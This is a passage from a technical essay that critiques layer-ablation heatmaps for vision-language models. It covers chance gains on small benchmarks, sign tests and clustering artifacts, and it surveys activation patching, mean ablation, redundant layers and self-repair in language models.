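where $P_{\text{without}}$ and $P_{\text{with}}$ are the perplexities for the two images and $P_{\text{patched}}$ is the perplexity after the replacement. Suppose the perplexity is 9 without the object and 3 with it. A head whose activations bring it down from 9 to 6 has a mediation fraction of 0.5, because it closes half the gap. If its activations raise the perplexity to 10, the fraction is about −0.17.

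Most heads had values near zero, so by this measure they neither helped nor interfered. The heads with large positive values were mostly in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA and 16 to 22 of InternVL. Many heads, particularly in InternVL, had negative values, which Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe as misleading or interfering effects.

A negative mediation fraction shows that a head's activations from one image made the right answer less likely when the rest of the model was processing another image. This differs from a positive score on a heatmap, because the head might still be useful when all the activations come from the same image. Schaumlöffel and colleagues suggest that the two sets of activations may be incompatible. When they zeroed groups of heads, accuracy at locating objects fell sharply for the most important heads and only slightly for those with mediation fractions near zero. Zeroing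 the negative heads as a group would be a more relevant test of interference. If accuracy then rose on new images, that would show interference in a specific set of heads, which a whole-layer score could easily hide.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Each explanation implies different conditions under which a gain should disappear. To test them, researchers could pick a large task without looking at its heatmap, use TaLo to choose a layer, and compare the unaltered and altered models on new questions in three ways.

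First, both models write their replies as usual. Second, the researchers ignore the written replies and take the option letter to which each model gives the highest probability, so that format and length no longer matter. Third, they cancel out letter preferences by asking each question four times and rotating the options, so that every option appears once under each letter. Suppose the model's log-probability for option $c$ under letter $k$ is $u_c + b_k$, where $u_c$ depends on the content and $b_k$ on the letter, plus a constant that is the same for all options. The total over the four rotations is then

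$$4u_c + b_A + b_B + b_C + b_D$$

plus a constant. The letter terms are the same for every option, so the option with the highest total is the one whose content the model favours. This works only to the extent that the effects of content and letter add up in this simple way.

| Explanation for the gain | Written replies | Option probabilities | Letter preferences cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in choosing the layer | No gain | No gain | No gain |
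| Better format or length | Gain | No gain | No gain |
| Change in preferred letter | Gain | Gain | No gain |
| Overwriting of correct answers | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Compromise between tasks | Gain | Gain | Gain |

The altered model would also have to score clearly above guessing, because a disturbance that only disrupts a systematic mistake could pass all three comparisons.

Two more measurements would help separate the last two explanations. If the layer overwrites correct answers, then on the questions the altered model gets right, the unaltered model's intermediate answers should be right just before that layer and wrong after it. If the layer holds a poor compromise, training only that layer on the task should make it helpful, so that zeroing it afterwards lowers accuracy.

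## How much of a heatmap is chance or general damage

Almost any change to a network alters some of its answers, and some of those changes will correct wrong answers by chance. A heatmap can therefore contain red cells even if no layer interferes with any task. Tasks can also have similar rows without sharing an ability, if changing one layer hurts performance on all of them.

### A heatmap without interfering layers

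Suppose a task has 30 questions, and altering any layer gives each question a 2% chance of changing from wrong to right and a 2% chance of changing from right to wrong. The expected score is then zero at every layer.

A net gain of two questions or more, which raises accuracy by at least 6.7 points, has the probability

$$\sum_{k=2}^{30} \binom{30}{k}\, 0.04^k\, 0.96^{30-k} \cdot P\Big(G_k \ge \tfrac{k+2}{2}\Big) \approx 0.075$$

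where $k$ is the number of answers that change and $G_k$ is the number of heads in $k$ tosses of a fair coin. Most of this probability (5.5 of the 7.5 percentage points) comes from cases where exactly two answers change and both are corrections.

A gain this large is fairly unlikely at any one layer, but a row of the heatmap has 32 chances to produce it. If the layers are independent, the probability that at least one of them does is

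$$1 - (1 - 0.075)^{32} \approx 0.92$$

An average row would have 2.4 layers with such a gain and 2.4 with a loss of the same size. With 1% chances instead of 2%, the probability of such a gain would be 2.8% for any one layer and 60% for at least one layer in the row.

The 30 questions match an MMMU subject, as Yue and colleagues and the documentation of EvalScope, an evaluation package, both confirm.

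Liu and colleagues take the shares of tasks that gained more than 5% (54.1% for LLaVA-Next and 75.6% for Qwen-VL) as direct evidence of interfering layers. The invented model has no interfering layers and produces such gains in 60% to 92% of tasks, so these shares alone are not evidence of interference. They don't show that the gains are due to chance either, because altering a real layer probably lowers accuracy on average, which would make chance gains rarer than in the example.

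To keep the chance of a false alarm anywhere in a row of 32 layers below 5%, each layer has to pass a test at a significance level of 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. Even if disabling a layer made no correct answers wrong, it would have to fix 11 wrong answers out of 30 questions, a gain of 37 points. For a heatmap of all 30 MMMU subjects, which has 960 cells, it would have to fix 16.

### Why answers change in both directions

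*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) examines how compressing text-only language models, for example by storing the weights at lower precision, changes their individual answers. Accuracy usually stayed within 2 points of the original, but 5% or more of the answers often switched between right and wrong. As the researchers dropped more of the final layers of a Llama 2 model, the number of switches rose almost linearly, although accuracy changed little.

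Gains and losses can nearly cancel because models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so those answers change more often. This helps offset the fact that only one of the three options a wrong answer can change to is right, whereas any change to a right answer makes it wrong. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the gap in probability between the top two options on MMLU averaged 0.72 when the answer was right and 0.49 when it was wrong. Mild compression to 8 bits changed 4.7% of its right answers and 7.9% of its wrong ones.

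For a model that gets half its questions right, these figures mean about 2.4% of all questions go from right to wrong. On about 4% of all questions, the model changes a wrong answer, and if slightly more than a third of these answers change to the right option, 1.5% of all questions go from wrong to right. The 2% in the invented example is therefore a realistic rate for a small disturbance. Liu and colleagues report only net scores, so the rate for zeroing one attention part of LLaVA-Next is unknown.

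*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* derives the rate from the number of close calls. Let $g$ be the gap between the model's two highest scores before it turns them into probabilities, and $\rho(0)$ the density of questions with a gap near zero. If a disturbance adds independent random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each score, and $\sigma$ is small, the share of top choices that change is approximately

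$$\frac{\rho(0)\,\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

If 14% of questions have gaps spread evenly between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 changes the top choice on about 4% of questions. Compression has a fairly similar effect to random noise, though it isn't purely random. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports that noise of this kind changed a median of 14% more choices than compression did when both changed the model's probabilities by the same overall amount.

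### Layers that share the same close calls

The layers of a real model are not independent, because when the model is nearly tied between answers, altering any layer can change which one it picks. A row is therefore less likely to show a gain in at least one layer than if the layers were independent. If every layer changed exactly the same answers, the probability for the row would be 7.5%, the same as for one layer.

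A few borderline questions can also turn a whole row red. All 32 scores in a row use the same baseline, so bad luck in the unaltered run raises all of them. Suppose four of a task's 30 questions are so borderline that any disturbance gives the model an even chance on each, and the unaltered model happened to get all four wrong. An altered model would get two of them right on average, and at least two with probability 11/16, so about 22 of the 32 layers would show a gain of 6.7 points or more.

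A baseline this unlucky occurs in one of every 16 such tasks, or about six in 100. An equally lucky baseline would turn the row blue. Liu and colleagues left out tasks with mostly blue rows and focused on tasks where the model did poorly, so they may have favoured tasks with unlucky baselines.

Chance matters most where the unaltered model is already close to guessing. Yue and colleagues report that random choice scores 22.1% on MMMU's validation questions. If a model guesses on a subject both before and after an intervention, and the two sets of guesses are unrelated, it answers at least two more questions correctly after the intervention about a third of the time. MMMU's original scoring software adds to the effect of chance by picking an option at random when it can't find a valid answer in a multiple-choice reply, so a reply garbled by an intervention can still earn a point. Liu and colleagues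 used VLMEvalKit instead, which may treat such replies differently.

Reporting accuracy relative to a baseline makes chance variation look larger. Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, skipped layers in several text-only models and reported accuracy as a percentage of the baseline. They warn that large swings reflect sampling noise when the baseline is near the floor, such as 10% or less. Scores also fluctuate when the baseline is higher. LLaDA, a model that generates text by gradually filling in masked words, kept 108% of its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems after losing two layers, 87% after four and 105% after five. The 108% is a rise from 38% to 41%, and the standard error of a 38% score on 500 problems is about 2.2 percentage points.

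### The largest gains from TaLo

TaLo, which picks one layer to disable using 10 to 20 labelled questions, produced gains of up to 20 points on new questions. Most of the largest gains come from ScienceQA topics with very few test questions. Liu and colleagues don't state how many, but Maps probably had 42. Qwen2-VL's accuracy on that topic rose from 28.6% to 45.2%, which matches 12 and 19 correct answers out of 42, and all the other accuracies they report on Maps are also multiples of 1/42. A test set of 84 questions would fit only if every number of correct answers happened to be even.

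A sign test shows how much evidence such a gain provides. If disabling the layer has no systematic effect, each answer that switches is equally likely to switch in either direction. When $k$ answers switch and all of them are corrections, the probability of a result at least this one-sided, in either direction, is

$$p = 2 \cdot \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

This is the best case for TaLo, because it assumes that the altered model got every question right that the original model did. The test sizes in the table are inferred.

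| Task and model | Gain with 10, 15 and 20 selection questions | Test questions | Largest net gain | Best-case $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography of the Americas, LLaVA-Next | +20.0, +5.0, +20.0 | 20 | 4 questions | 0.125 |
| Force and motion, Qwen2-VL | +5.9, −5.9, +17.6 | 17 | 3 questions | 0.25 |
| Maps, Qwen2-VL | +2.4, +16.6, 0.0 | 42 | 7 questions | 0.016 |
| Solutions, Qwen2-VL | +2.2, +8.9, +15.6 | 45 | 7 questions | 0.016 |
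| Physical Geography, LLaVA-Next | +6.9, +10.4, +3.5 | 29 | 3 questions | 0.25 |

The net gain of seven answers on Maps, which Liu and colleagues highlight in their abstract, looks significant by itself ($p = 0.016$). But if the altered model corrected ten answers and spoiled three, the net gain would still be seven and $p$ would rise to 0.09. The Maps gain is also the largest of 60 results in their main table (ten tasks, two models and three sizes of selection set), and chance could easily produce a $p$ of 0.016 among that many results.

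The baseline for Maps varied nearly as much as the score. The unaltered Qwen2-VL got 12 of 42 questions right in the runs with 10 and 15 selection questions but only 7 in the run with 20, a drop of 11.9 points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that baselines vary on small tasks, so they focus on the improvement over the baseline. This is the right comparison if both models answer the same questions, but the difference between two small counts is still imprecise.

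Larger tasks provide better evidence, but how much better depends on how many wrong answers the altered model corrected and how many right ones it spoiled, which Liu and colleagues don't report. On instance reasoning, LLaVA-Next's scores are consistent with a rise from 130 to 140 correct answers out of 240. If the altered model corrected ten answers and spoiled none, $p$ is 0.002, but if it corrected 22 and spoiled 12, $p$ is about 0.12.

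### Held-out questions and repeated selection

Liu and colleagues tested TaLo on held-out questions. A layer chosen by luck should give no gain on average on new questions, so the test is a good answer to the objection that one of 32 layers will always look helpful by luck.

LLaVA-Next passes this test rather well. All ten tasks in the main table improved with 10 selection questions, and again with 15. If each task were equally likely to rise or fall, ten rises would have a two-sided $p$ of 0.002. With 20 selection questions, seven tasks improved and two got worse. Qwen2-VL's results look like chance. Five tasks improved and three got worse with 10 questions, five improved and five got worse with 15, and two improved and five got worse with 20.

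The choice of tasks remains a problem even for LLaVA-Next. If some tasks entered the table because the unaltered model had, by chance, missed many questions where it was nearly undecided between answers, disabling almost any layer would have raised their scores, including on the held-out questions. Ten gains out of ten would then show little about the layers that TaLo selected. Disabling a randomly chosen layer on the same tasks would show whether the choice of layer mattered.

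Chance is unlikely to explain every gain from removing layers, because Naim and colleagues found gains in text-only models on validation sets with hundreds of questions. If some of these gains come from changes in answer format, they are still real effects of removing the layer, not sampling noise.

Liu and colleagues also use a bootstrap to answer the objection that their results are due to chance. They repeated the selection 50 times with resampled questions, and TaLo kept choosing the same few layers. Because these layers differed between mathematics and instance reasoning, they argue that TaLo must be finding real conflicts specific to each task, not layers that are redundant everywhere.

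TaLo settles persistent ties in favour of the layer closest to the output, but this rule can't be the main reason for the consistency. Frequent ties would push the choices towards layer 32, whereas TaLo selected layers 6 and 11 for these two tasks in a related experiment, and both are far from the output. The rule could still make the results look more precise than they are. If layers 9, 10 and 11 often tied, for example, TaLo would choose layer 11 each time. The rule is a more plausible explanation for layer 31, which TaLo selected for science and technology.

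The bootstrap has a more basic limit, because it resamples the same pool of questions. Suppose that, in a pool of 40 questions, disabling layer 11 produces a net gain of three correct answers by chance, while disabling any other layer gives a net gain of at most one. Many selection sets drawn from that pool would favour layer 11, even if disabling it had no effect on questions in general. A stable choice shows that the result doesn't depend on a few questions in the pool. To show that the choice generalises, researchers would have to repeat the selection with a second pool that has no questions in common with the first.

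### Seven clusters of tasks

Liu and colleagues base their claim that layers are organised by ability on the distance between tasks' interaction vectors, defined as one minus their Pearson correlation. The distance is 0 for vectors with the same pattern, 1 for uncorrelated vectors and 2 for exact opposites. They used these distances to sort nearly 100 tasks into seven clusters, which they named.

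| Cluster | Tasks that fit the name | Tasks that fit less well |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry | Cities, informational texts |
| Analytical reasoning | Visual reasoning, instance reasoning | Image emotion, magnets |
| Scientific knowledge | Chemistry, physics, astronomy | Literature, art and design |
| Integrative reasoning | Logical reasoning, persuasive strategies | Accounting, pharmacy |
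| Perceptual categorisation | Text recognition, object localisation | Solutions, states of matter |
| Predictive reasoning | Future prediction, velocity and acceleration | Music, context clues |
| Relational understanding | Social, physical and natural relations | State capitals, ancient Mesopotamia |

The first cluster is the most convincing, apart from its reliance on MathVista. The others are so broad that several names would fit each of them. Ten task names, including psychology, economics and sociology, appear in two clusters each. Some may be different tasks from different benchmarks, but if the rows reflected ability, tasks with the same name should usually be close together.

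Tasks can also cluster because they share questions. Sociology and literature are in the same cluster as humanities and social science, one of MMMU's six broad disciplines. If the discipline's row includes the sociology and literature questions, the three rows are bound to be similar.

Unrelated rows can also look similar. The correlation between two rows of 32 random scores has a standard deviation of about 0.18. A set of 100 tasks has 4,950 pairs, and about 250 would correlate above 0.35 or below −0.35 by chance. A clustering algorithm will form groups from such pairs whether or not the tasks have anything in common.

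Liu and colleagues respond to this concern on their project page with two measures. The adjusted Rand index measures how well two groupings of the same items agree, with 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. They report 0.72 ± 0.24, without stating which groupings they compared. The silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are. For one task it is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

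where $a$ is the task's average distance to the others in its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The clusters scored 0.61, which fell to 0.32 when Liu and colleagues shuffled the task labels.

The drop suggests that the grouping isn't arbitrary, but the remaining 0.32 is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain which procedure it used. Randomly assigning tasks to clusters should give a score near or below zero. If the scores were instead shuffled in some way and the tasks clustered again, about half of the original separation remained after the shuffle. Neither measure tests whether the clusters reflect abilities, because clusters can be stable and well separated for other reasons, including general damage.

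### How one destructive layer makes tasks look alike

Take two invented tasks with these scores at six layers:

| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −40 | −2 | +1 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Second | −35 | +1 | −2 | +2 | −1 | 0 |

The two tasks' layer sensitivities have a correlation of 0.98, which is a distance of 0.02 by Liu and colleagues' measure, so they look almost identical. That match depends on layer 1, where a change breaks the model. Without layer 1, the correlation is −0.77 and the distance is 1.77, so the tasks tend to respond in opposite ways to changes in the other layers.

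In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found layers whose removal severely damages the model in three text-only models, and called them cornerstone layers. They also estimated the Shapley value of each attention and MLP part, meaning its average contribution to accuracy across many combinations of other parts. In Llama-3-8B, three of the 64 parts accounted for 29% of the total. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, removing one cornerstone part lowered accuracy by 36.7% on average, compared with 0.9% for any other part. The attention part of the first layer was a cornerstone in all three models.

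One of Liu and colleagues' experiments suggests that LLaVA-Next's heatmaps lack a deep blue column at the first layer, though one might be expected because the model's backbone began as Llama-3-8B. When they zeroed the attention parts of layers 1 and 6 together, the model scored 61.9% on coarse perception, only 3.8 points below the baseline. If layer 1 is the first layer, as their numbering from 1 to 32 implies, its attention part is not a cornerstone in LLaVA-Next. If their software counted from 0, layer 1 is the second layer, and the experiment didn't zero the first layer's attention part.

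It's uncertain how much general damage affects the clusters based only on attention. It would certainly affect clusters based on MLP parts, because altering the early or final MLP parts of LLaVA-Next sharply lowered accuracy on all six MMStar abilities.

Subtracting each layer's average score across tasks removes general damage from the heatmap, but not completely when disabling a layer reduces the model to guessing. Suppose disabling layer 1 lowers every task to 25%. Tasks that began at 75% lose 50 points and tasks that began at 35% lose 10. With equal numbers of each, the average change is −30 points, and subtracting it leaves −20 for the easy tasks and +20 for the hard ones. The tasks would then cluster by difficulty. It is safer to also repeat the clustering without the destructive layers and see which groups remain.

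### Agreement between two interventions

Liu and colleagues also cite the strong correlation between accuracies under zeroing and under weights of $1/N$. This is weak evidence because the two interventions are probably similar, and because the correlation would be high even if they had nothing in common.

This is because the comparison uses raw accuracies, not changes from the baseline. An easy task has a high accuracy under both interventions and a hard task has a low one. If task baselines have a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{task}}$, and each intervention adds an unrelated effect with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{layer}}$, the expected correlation is

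$$r = \frac{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{layer}}^2}$$

LLaVA-Next's baseline accuracy on the six MMStar abilities ranges from about 28% for mathematics to 67% for coarse perception, with a standard deviation of 13 points. If altering a layer typically shifts accuracy by 3 points, the correlation would be 0.95 even with no agreement about which layers matter.

A fairer comparison would correlate the two sets of scores across layers, one task at a time. The task's difficulty would not affect the result, because it is the same at every layer. The comparison should again exclude any layer where both interventions break the model.

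### A procedure that would separate signal from noise

Researchers could start by measuring how often an unaltered model's answers change between runs. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes how Blagojevich and Sunderland did this for compressed models that choose among fixed options. They counted only the changes beyond those caused by restarting the software, switching inference engines or changing how many questions the model processed at once. Several runs of the unaltered model would give a similar baseline for a heatmap.

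The next step is to split the questions in half before drawing any heatmap, using one half to choose both the tasks and the layers and the other only for the final test. TaLo uses separate questions to choose the layer, but apparently not to choose the task.

Researchers should run both models on the same questions from the final half and report how many answers the intervention corrected and how many it changed from right to wrong, because the sign test needs both counts.

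If they search for interfering layers across a whole row, they also need to correct for the search. Dividing the significance level by 32 is simple but too strict when layers change the same answers. A shuffled control takes this into account:

1. For each question and layer, record +1 for a correction, −1 for a spoiled answer and 0 for no change.
2. Toss a coin for each question. On heads, reverse the signs of that question's entries at every layer.
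3. Add up the entries at each layer and note the largest total.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and count how often the largest total is at least as large as the real one.

The coin reverses all of a question's entries together, so the shuffled data keep the correlations between layers. Suppose all 32 layers correct the same two questions and change nothing else. The heatmap then has a solid red row that looks like strong evidence, but $p$ is 0.25 because both questions keep their plus signs in a quarter of the shuffles.

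A random-layer control tests whether the choice of layer matters. Goel and colleagues included one when they skipped layers in LLaDA. With six layers skipped, the model kept 94% of its original accuracy on school mathematics and 83% on programming when their method chose the layers, but 77% and 36% when the layers were random. TaLo could similarly be compared with a layer drawn at random for each task, ideally over many draws.

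All of this requires far more questions than most heatmap cells have. Suppose disabling a layer turns 5% of answers from wrong to right and 2% from right to wrong, for a true gain of 3 points. Researchers need about 600 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual 5% significance level if they name the layer in advance, and about 1,250 if they test all 32 layers with the simple correction. MMMU subjects and MMStar abilities have far fewer questions than that. SEED-Bench's 12 groups average almost 1,600, but some are much smaller. The accuracies that Liu and colleagues report for text understanding, the group closest to reading a street sign, are consistent with a test set of 56 questions.

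## Why a sensitive layer need not be where knowledge is stored

Suppose a drop in one cell of a heatmap is large, recurs on new questions and doesn't come from a change in answer format. It is tempting to conclude that the layer holds the knowledge for the task. The argument has three lines:

1. Altering layer L lowers accuracy on task T.
2. So performance on T depends on L.
3. So the knowledge that T requires is in L.

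The converse argument is that if a cell is near zero, altering layer L leaves accuracy on task T unchanged, so T doesn't depend on L, and therefore L holds nothing relevant to T.

The step from line 1 to line 2 is sound if "depends" means only that, on these questions, the model needs something from L that the experimenter's replacement doesn't provide. The step to line 3 is much weaker, because "in L" usually means stored in the layer's weights, and dependence is only one of four things that locating an ability in a layer can mean. The model may need L because every task does, because later layers malfunction without it, or because L passes on information without storing it.

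### Layers that pass information on

*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) studied how eleven open models answer when an image contradicts their prior expectations. In the second half of each network, a small set of attention heads moves evidence about the object from the image tokens to the answer position. When the researchers removed these heads, the models fell back on their prior expectations. A heatmap for such questions would probably show losses at the layers that contain the heads. But the heads move evidence that is already in the image tokens, so they needn't store anything about the object.

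Counterfactual patching can reveal this kind of transport. The experimenter replaces an activation with its value from a run on a second input that differs in one chosen way. Token swapping does this to the image tokens, as with the Rue de Rivoli and Rue de Rennes signs. Swapping the output of layer 12's attention part instead would show whether that output carries the street's name.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why inserting activations from another prompt is more informative than zeroing them. A model that completes "The Colosseum is in" has to represent the landmark, the language and the kind of fact that should come next. Zeroing a part of the model does damage if that part matters for any of these. Inserting activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and inserting them from an Italian version of the sentence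 changes only the language.

Counterfactual patching also can't detect anything the two inputs have in common. Both street signs use the same alphabet, so a layer that stores the shapes of letters might produce the same useful output in both runs, and exchanging those outputs would change nothing. The method therefore shows which layers carry the difference between two pictures, but the model may store the knowledge it needs to interpret them in other layers.

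Editing a layer's weights can change a model's answer even if that layer didn't hold the original fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared editing with causal tracing in text-only models. Causal tracing corrupts the input and then restores activations one place at a time. The tracing results didn't indicate which layer to edit to change a fact, and edits often succeeded at layers where the fact didn't appear to be stored.

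### Layers that every task needs

A layer may do something that isn't specific to the task, such as matching an answer to its option letter. To check for this, researchers need a contrasting task that shares as much as possible with the original. In the street sign example, they could keep the photographs and the four-option format but ask for the sign's colour. The scores below are invented.

| Disabled layer | Name on the sign | Colour of the sign |
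|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | −30 | −29 |
| Layer 12 | −30 | −2 |

The first column alone does not distinguish the two layers. The second suggests that layer 3 does something both questions need, while layer 12 matters more for reading.

A heatmap's many rows don't necessarily provide this control, because they often come from different benchmarks with different images, formats and baselines, any of which could cause a contrast. Even with matched questions, the harder task may simply be easier to disrupt. A third layer with the opposite pattern, where colour suffers and reading doesn't, would be more convincing evidence, because a difference in difficulty can't explain both patterns.

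Research on circuits, which are sets of model parts that together perform a task, distinguishes specificity from necessity. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measures both, so a circuit doesn't count as specific to its task if removing it damages unrelated tasks just as much.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues compared two tasks in VLMs, though they altered the image tokens entering the language backbone rather than a layer. They replaced the tokens covering an object with the average image token from a large photograph collection, then tested whether the models could still classify and locate the object. Performance fell on both tasks, and it fell more on locating. If they had tested only locating, the object's tokens might have appeared to hold its position and little else.

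### Layers whose removal disturbs later ones

Zeroing a layer also removes whatever it adds equally to every input, so accuracy can fall even if the layer had no information about the question.

Suppose a layer before layer 12 adds 1 to one coordinate of the residual stream if the sign in a photograph reads "Rue de Rivoli" and subtracts 1 if it reads "Rue de Rennes". Layer 12 then adds 5 to that coordinate for every photograph. A later layer produces the answer "Rue de Rivoli" whenever the total is above 5.

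| Output of layer 12 | Total for Rivoli | Total for Rennes | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered (5) | 6 | 4 | Both correct |
| Zeroed (0) | 1 | −1 | "Rue de Rennes" for both |
| Mean-patched (5) | 6 | 4 | Both correct |

Zeroing layer 12 reduces accuracy from 100% to 50% when there are equal numbers of each sign, even though the layer outputs 5 for every photograph. Mean patching, which replaces the layer's output with its average, leaves accuracy at 100% because the average is also 5.

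Studies of text-only models suggest that this is a practical problem. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that zeroing gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and suspected that later parts rely on the average output of earlier ones. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes a search for small sets of parts that could perform a task alone. The search had to keep more parts when it zeroed the rest than when it replaced them with averages, so zeroing made some parts look necessary that were not.

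Mean patching can err in the other direction. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean patching deletes only information that varies across the averaged examples. If a layer signals the presence of text for every photograph of a street sign, an average over street signs preserves that signal, and the layer looks irrelevant to reading. An average that includes landscapes and portraits would mostly remove the signal.

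Wang and colleagues faced this choice with sentences that mention Mary and John, then mention John again as he hands someone a drink. The model should name Mary as the recipient. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. An average over sentences of the original kind would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which the model uses to find the answer.

### Two layers that carry the same information

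The converse argument can fail even when the model behaves normally. Suppose layers 12 and 20 both bring the lettering on a sign to the text positions. The answer might need only one of these layers, or both. The table covers every combination.

| Layer 12 | Layer 20 | Answer if either is enough | Answer if both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Correct | Correct |
| Disabled | Intact | Correct | Wrong |
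| Intact | Disabled | Correct | Wrong |
| Disabled | Disabled | Wrong | Wrong |

A heatmap disrupts one layer at a time, so it doesn't test what happens when two layers are disrupted together. If either layer alone is enough to read lettering, both cells show zero loss and the ability seems to be in neither layer. If both layers are needed, each cell shows the full loss, and either layer could be mistaken for the ability's only location.

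Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects the first case to an old problem in the philosophy of causation. If two causes are each sufficient for an effect, removing just one doesn't prevent the effect, so a test that removes one cause at a time misses both.

Disabling the two layers together reveals the difference. Let $v_{12}$ and $v_{20}$ be the scores from disabling each layer alone, and $v_{12,20}$ the score from disabling both. Their interaction is

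$$I = v_{12,20} - v_{12} - v_{20}$$

Suppose the intact model scores 70%, and losing the lettering reduces this to the 25% expected from guessing. If either layer alone is enough, the interaction is $I = -45 - 0 - 0 = -45$. If both are needed, $I = -45 + 45 + 45 = +45$. If the layers contribute separately, say 20 and 25 points, $I = -45 + 20 + 25 = 0$.

A 32-layer backbone has 496 pairs of layers and 4,960 sets of three, so testing every combination soon takes a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues ran a paired experiment to look for further gains, but they tested only pairs containing a layer that TaLo had chosen, so their results don't cover the other pairs.

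Heimersheim and Nanda describe an alternative that takes less compute: restoring activations instead of removing them. The experimenter runs the model on a photograph with a blank sign and inserts one layer's output from a run on the photograph with the lettering. If either layer 12 or layer 20 is enough, inserting the output of either one restores the answer. If both are needed, inserting only one does not. Removing single layers therefore misses the first case and restoring them misses the second. A full sweep of both takes about twice as much compute as an ordinary heatmap.

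Restoration can also mislead, because a late layer's saved output already reflects the work of earlier layers. If layer 20 assembles the street name from letters that layer 12 collected, restoring layer 20 alone will produce the right answer. Layer 12 will then look unnecessary, even though layer 20's saved output depended on it.

A layer can also help build an intermediate result yet have no measurable effect on the answer. Mueller illustrates this with a standard example from philosophy. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would have lived if it had never moved. So even when each step in a chain depends on the one before, the last step may not depend on the first.

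In Pythia 70M, a small text-only model, researchers found an internal signal in layer 3 that helps the model continue numbered lists. They kept only parts of the model that affected the final answer, so the signal seemed to have no source. Mueller repeated the analysis, looking instead for parts that affected the strength of the signal, and found its sources. They included detectors for individual numbers in the model's first layer, runs of numbers in the next, and increasing sequences in the one after that. A heatmap records only final answers, so it could miss all of these detectors.

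### Backup parts in text-only models

In the truth table, both layers work all the time, but Wang and colleagues found parts of GPT-2 small that take over only after other parts fail. They studied sentences about Mary and John, in which three attention heads, which they called name movers, copied the correct name to the end of the sentence. Removing all three reduced the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one by only 5%, although the researchers had expected the model to fail. They measured this preference as the difference between the two names' scores before conversion to probabilities.

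Other heads had taken over. Wang and colleagues picked out the eight with the greatest direct influence on the answer after the removal and called them backup name movers. Before the removal, four of them had already behaved much like the original name movers, while others had done something different, such as copying both names equally. The researchers guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them.

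*The Hydra Effect* (2023) showed that dropout can't be the whole explanation, because its 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model was trained without it. The compensation took two forms. In one example, removing the attention in layer 18 caused the attention in layer 20 to contribute more. Some late MLPs that normally lower the leading word's score also lowered it less once the attention that had promoted the word was removed. Around the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost score.

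The paper uses a toy model to describe self-repair. The output is $y = x + f(x, u)$, where $u$ is the input and $x$ normally equals $u$. The backup $f$ adds nothing when $x$ equals $u$, but adds $u$ when $x$ takes any other value.

In the intact model, the backup is inactive and $y = u$. Setting $x$ to zero activates the backup, so $y$ is still $u$. An experimenter who looked only at the output would conclude that $x$ does nothing, though $x$ supplies the entire output in the intact model.

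Repair is usually incomplete, as *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) confirmed for individual heads in several models. Suppose a part contributes 10 points to the correct word's score, and when it is removed, later parts restore 70% of the loss. The word's score still drops by 3 points, but if the word was 4 points ahead of the next candidate, the answer stays the same and the layer's cell on a heatmap shows zero.

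### Two routes from the picture to the answer

VLMs have more scope for rerouting because visual information can reach the answer in two ways, and earlier studies disagreed about which one models use. Zhang and colleagues concluded from attention knockouts in LLaVA models that information passes from the image to the question's tokens and only then to the last position. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that information about an object stays concentrated in the tokens that cover it, and its knockout experiments suggested that information passes directly from the image to the last position.

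Salazar and colleagues tested both routes on three tasks: recognition (what an object is), relations (where one object is relative to another) and localisation (where an object is in the picture). For each task, they drew 400 simple images of coloured shapes and collected natural images. Their main model was Qwen3-VL-4B.

The researchers built pairs of images that had different answers to the same question. For natural images of objects on the left or right, they made the second image by mirroring the first. They kept only pairs for which the model answered the question correctly on both images. They then ran the model on one image, replaced the vectors of the question's tokens at every layer with those from the other image, and left the image tokens' vectors unchanged. The question's tokens now supported one answer and the image tokens the other, so the model's choice showed which it relied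 on.

For recognition, the answers followed the image tokens in 100% of cases with shapes and 96.7% with natural images. For relations, they followed the question's tokens in 98.0% and 91.4%. For localisation, they followed the image tokens in every case with shapes, but the question's tokens in 89.9% of cases with natural images. Salazar and colleagues suggest that a natural scene contains distractors, so the model may have to pick out the relevant object before it can give its location.

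To see where in the network the information moves, they also patched one layer at a time and calculated a restoration score:

$$\frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{original}}}{P_{\text{other}} - P_{\text{original}}}$$

Each $P$ is the model's probability for the answer that fits the second image. $P_{\text{original}}$ is measured on the first image, $P_{\text{other}}$ on the second, and $P_{\text{patched}}$ on the first with vectors from the second inserted. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it had the same effect as replacing the whole image.

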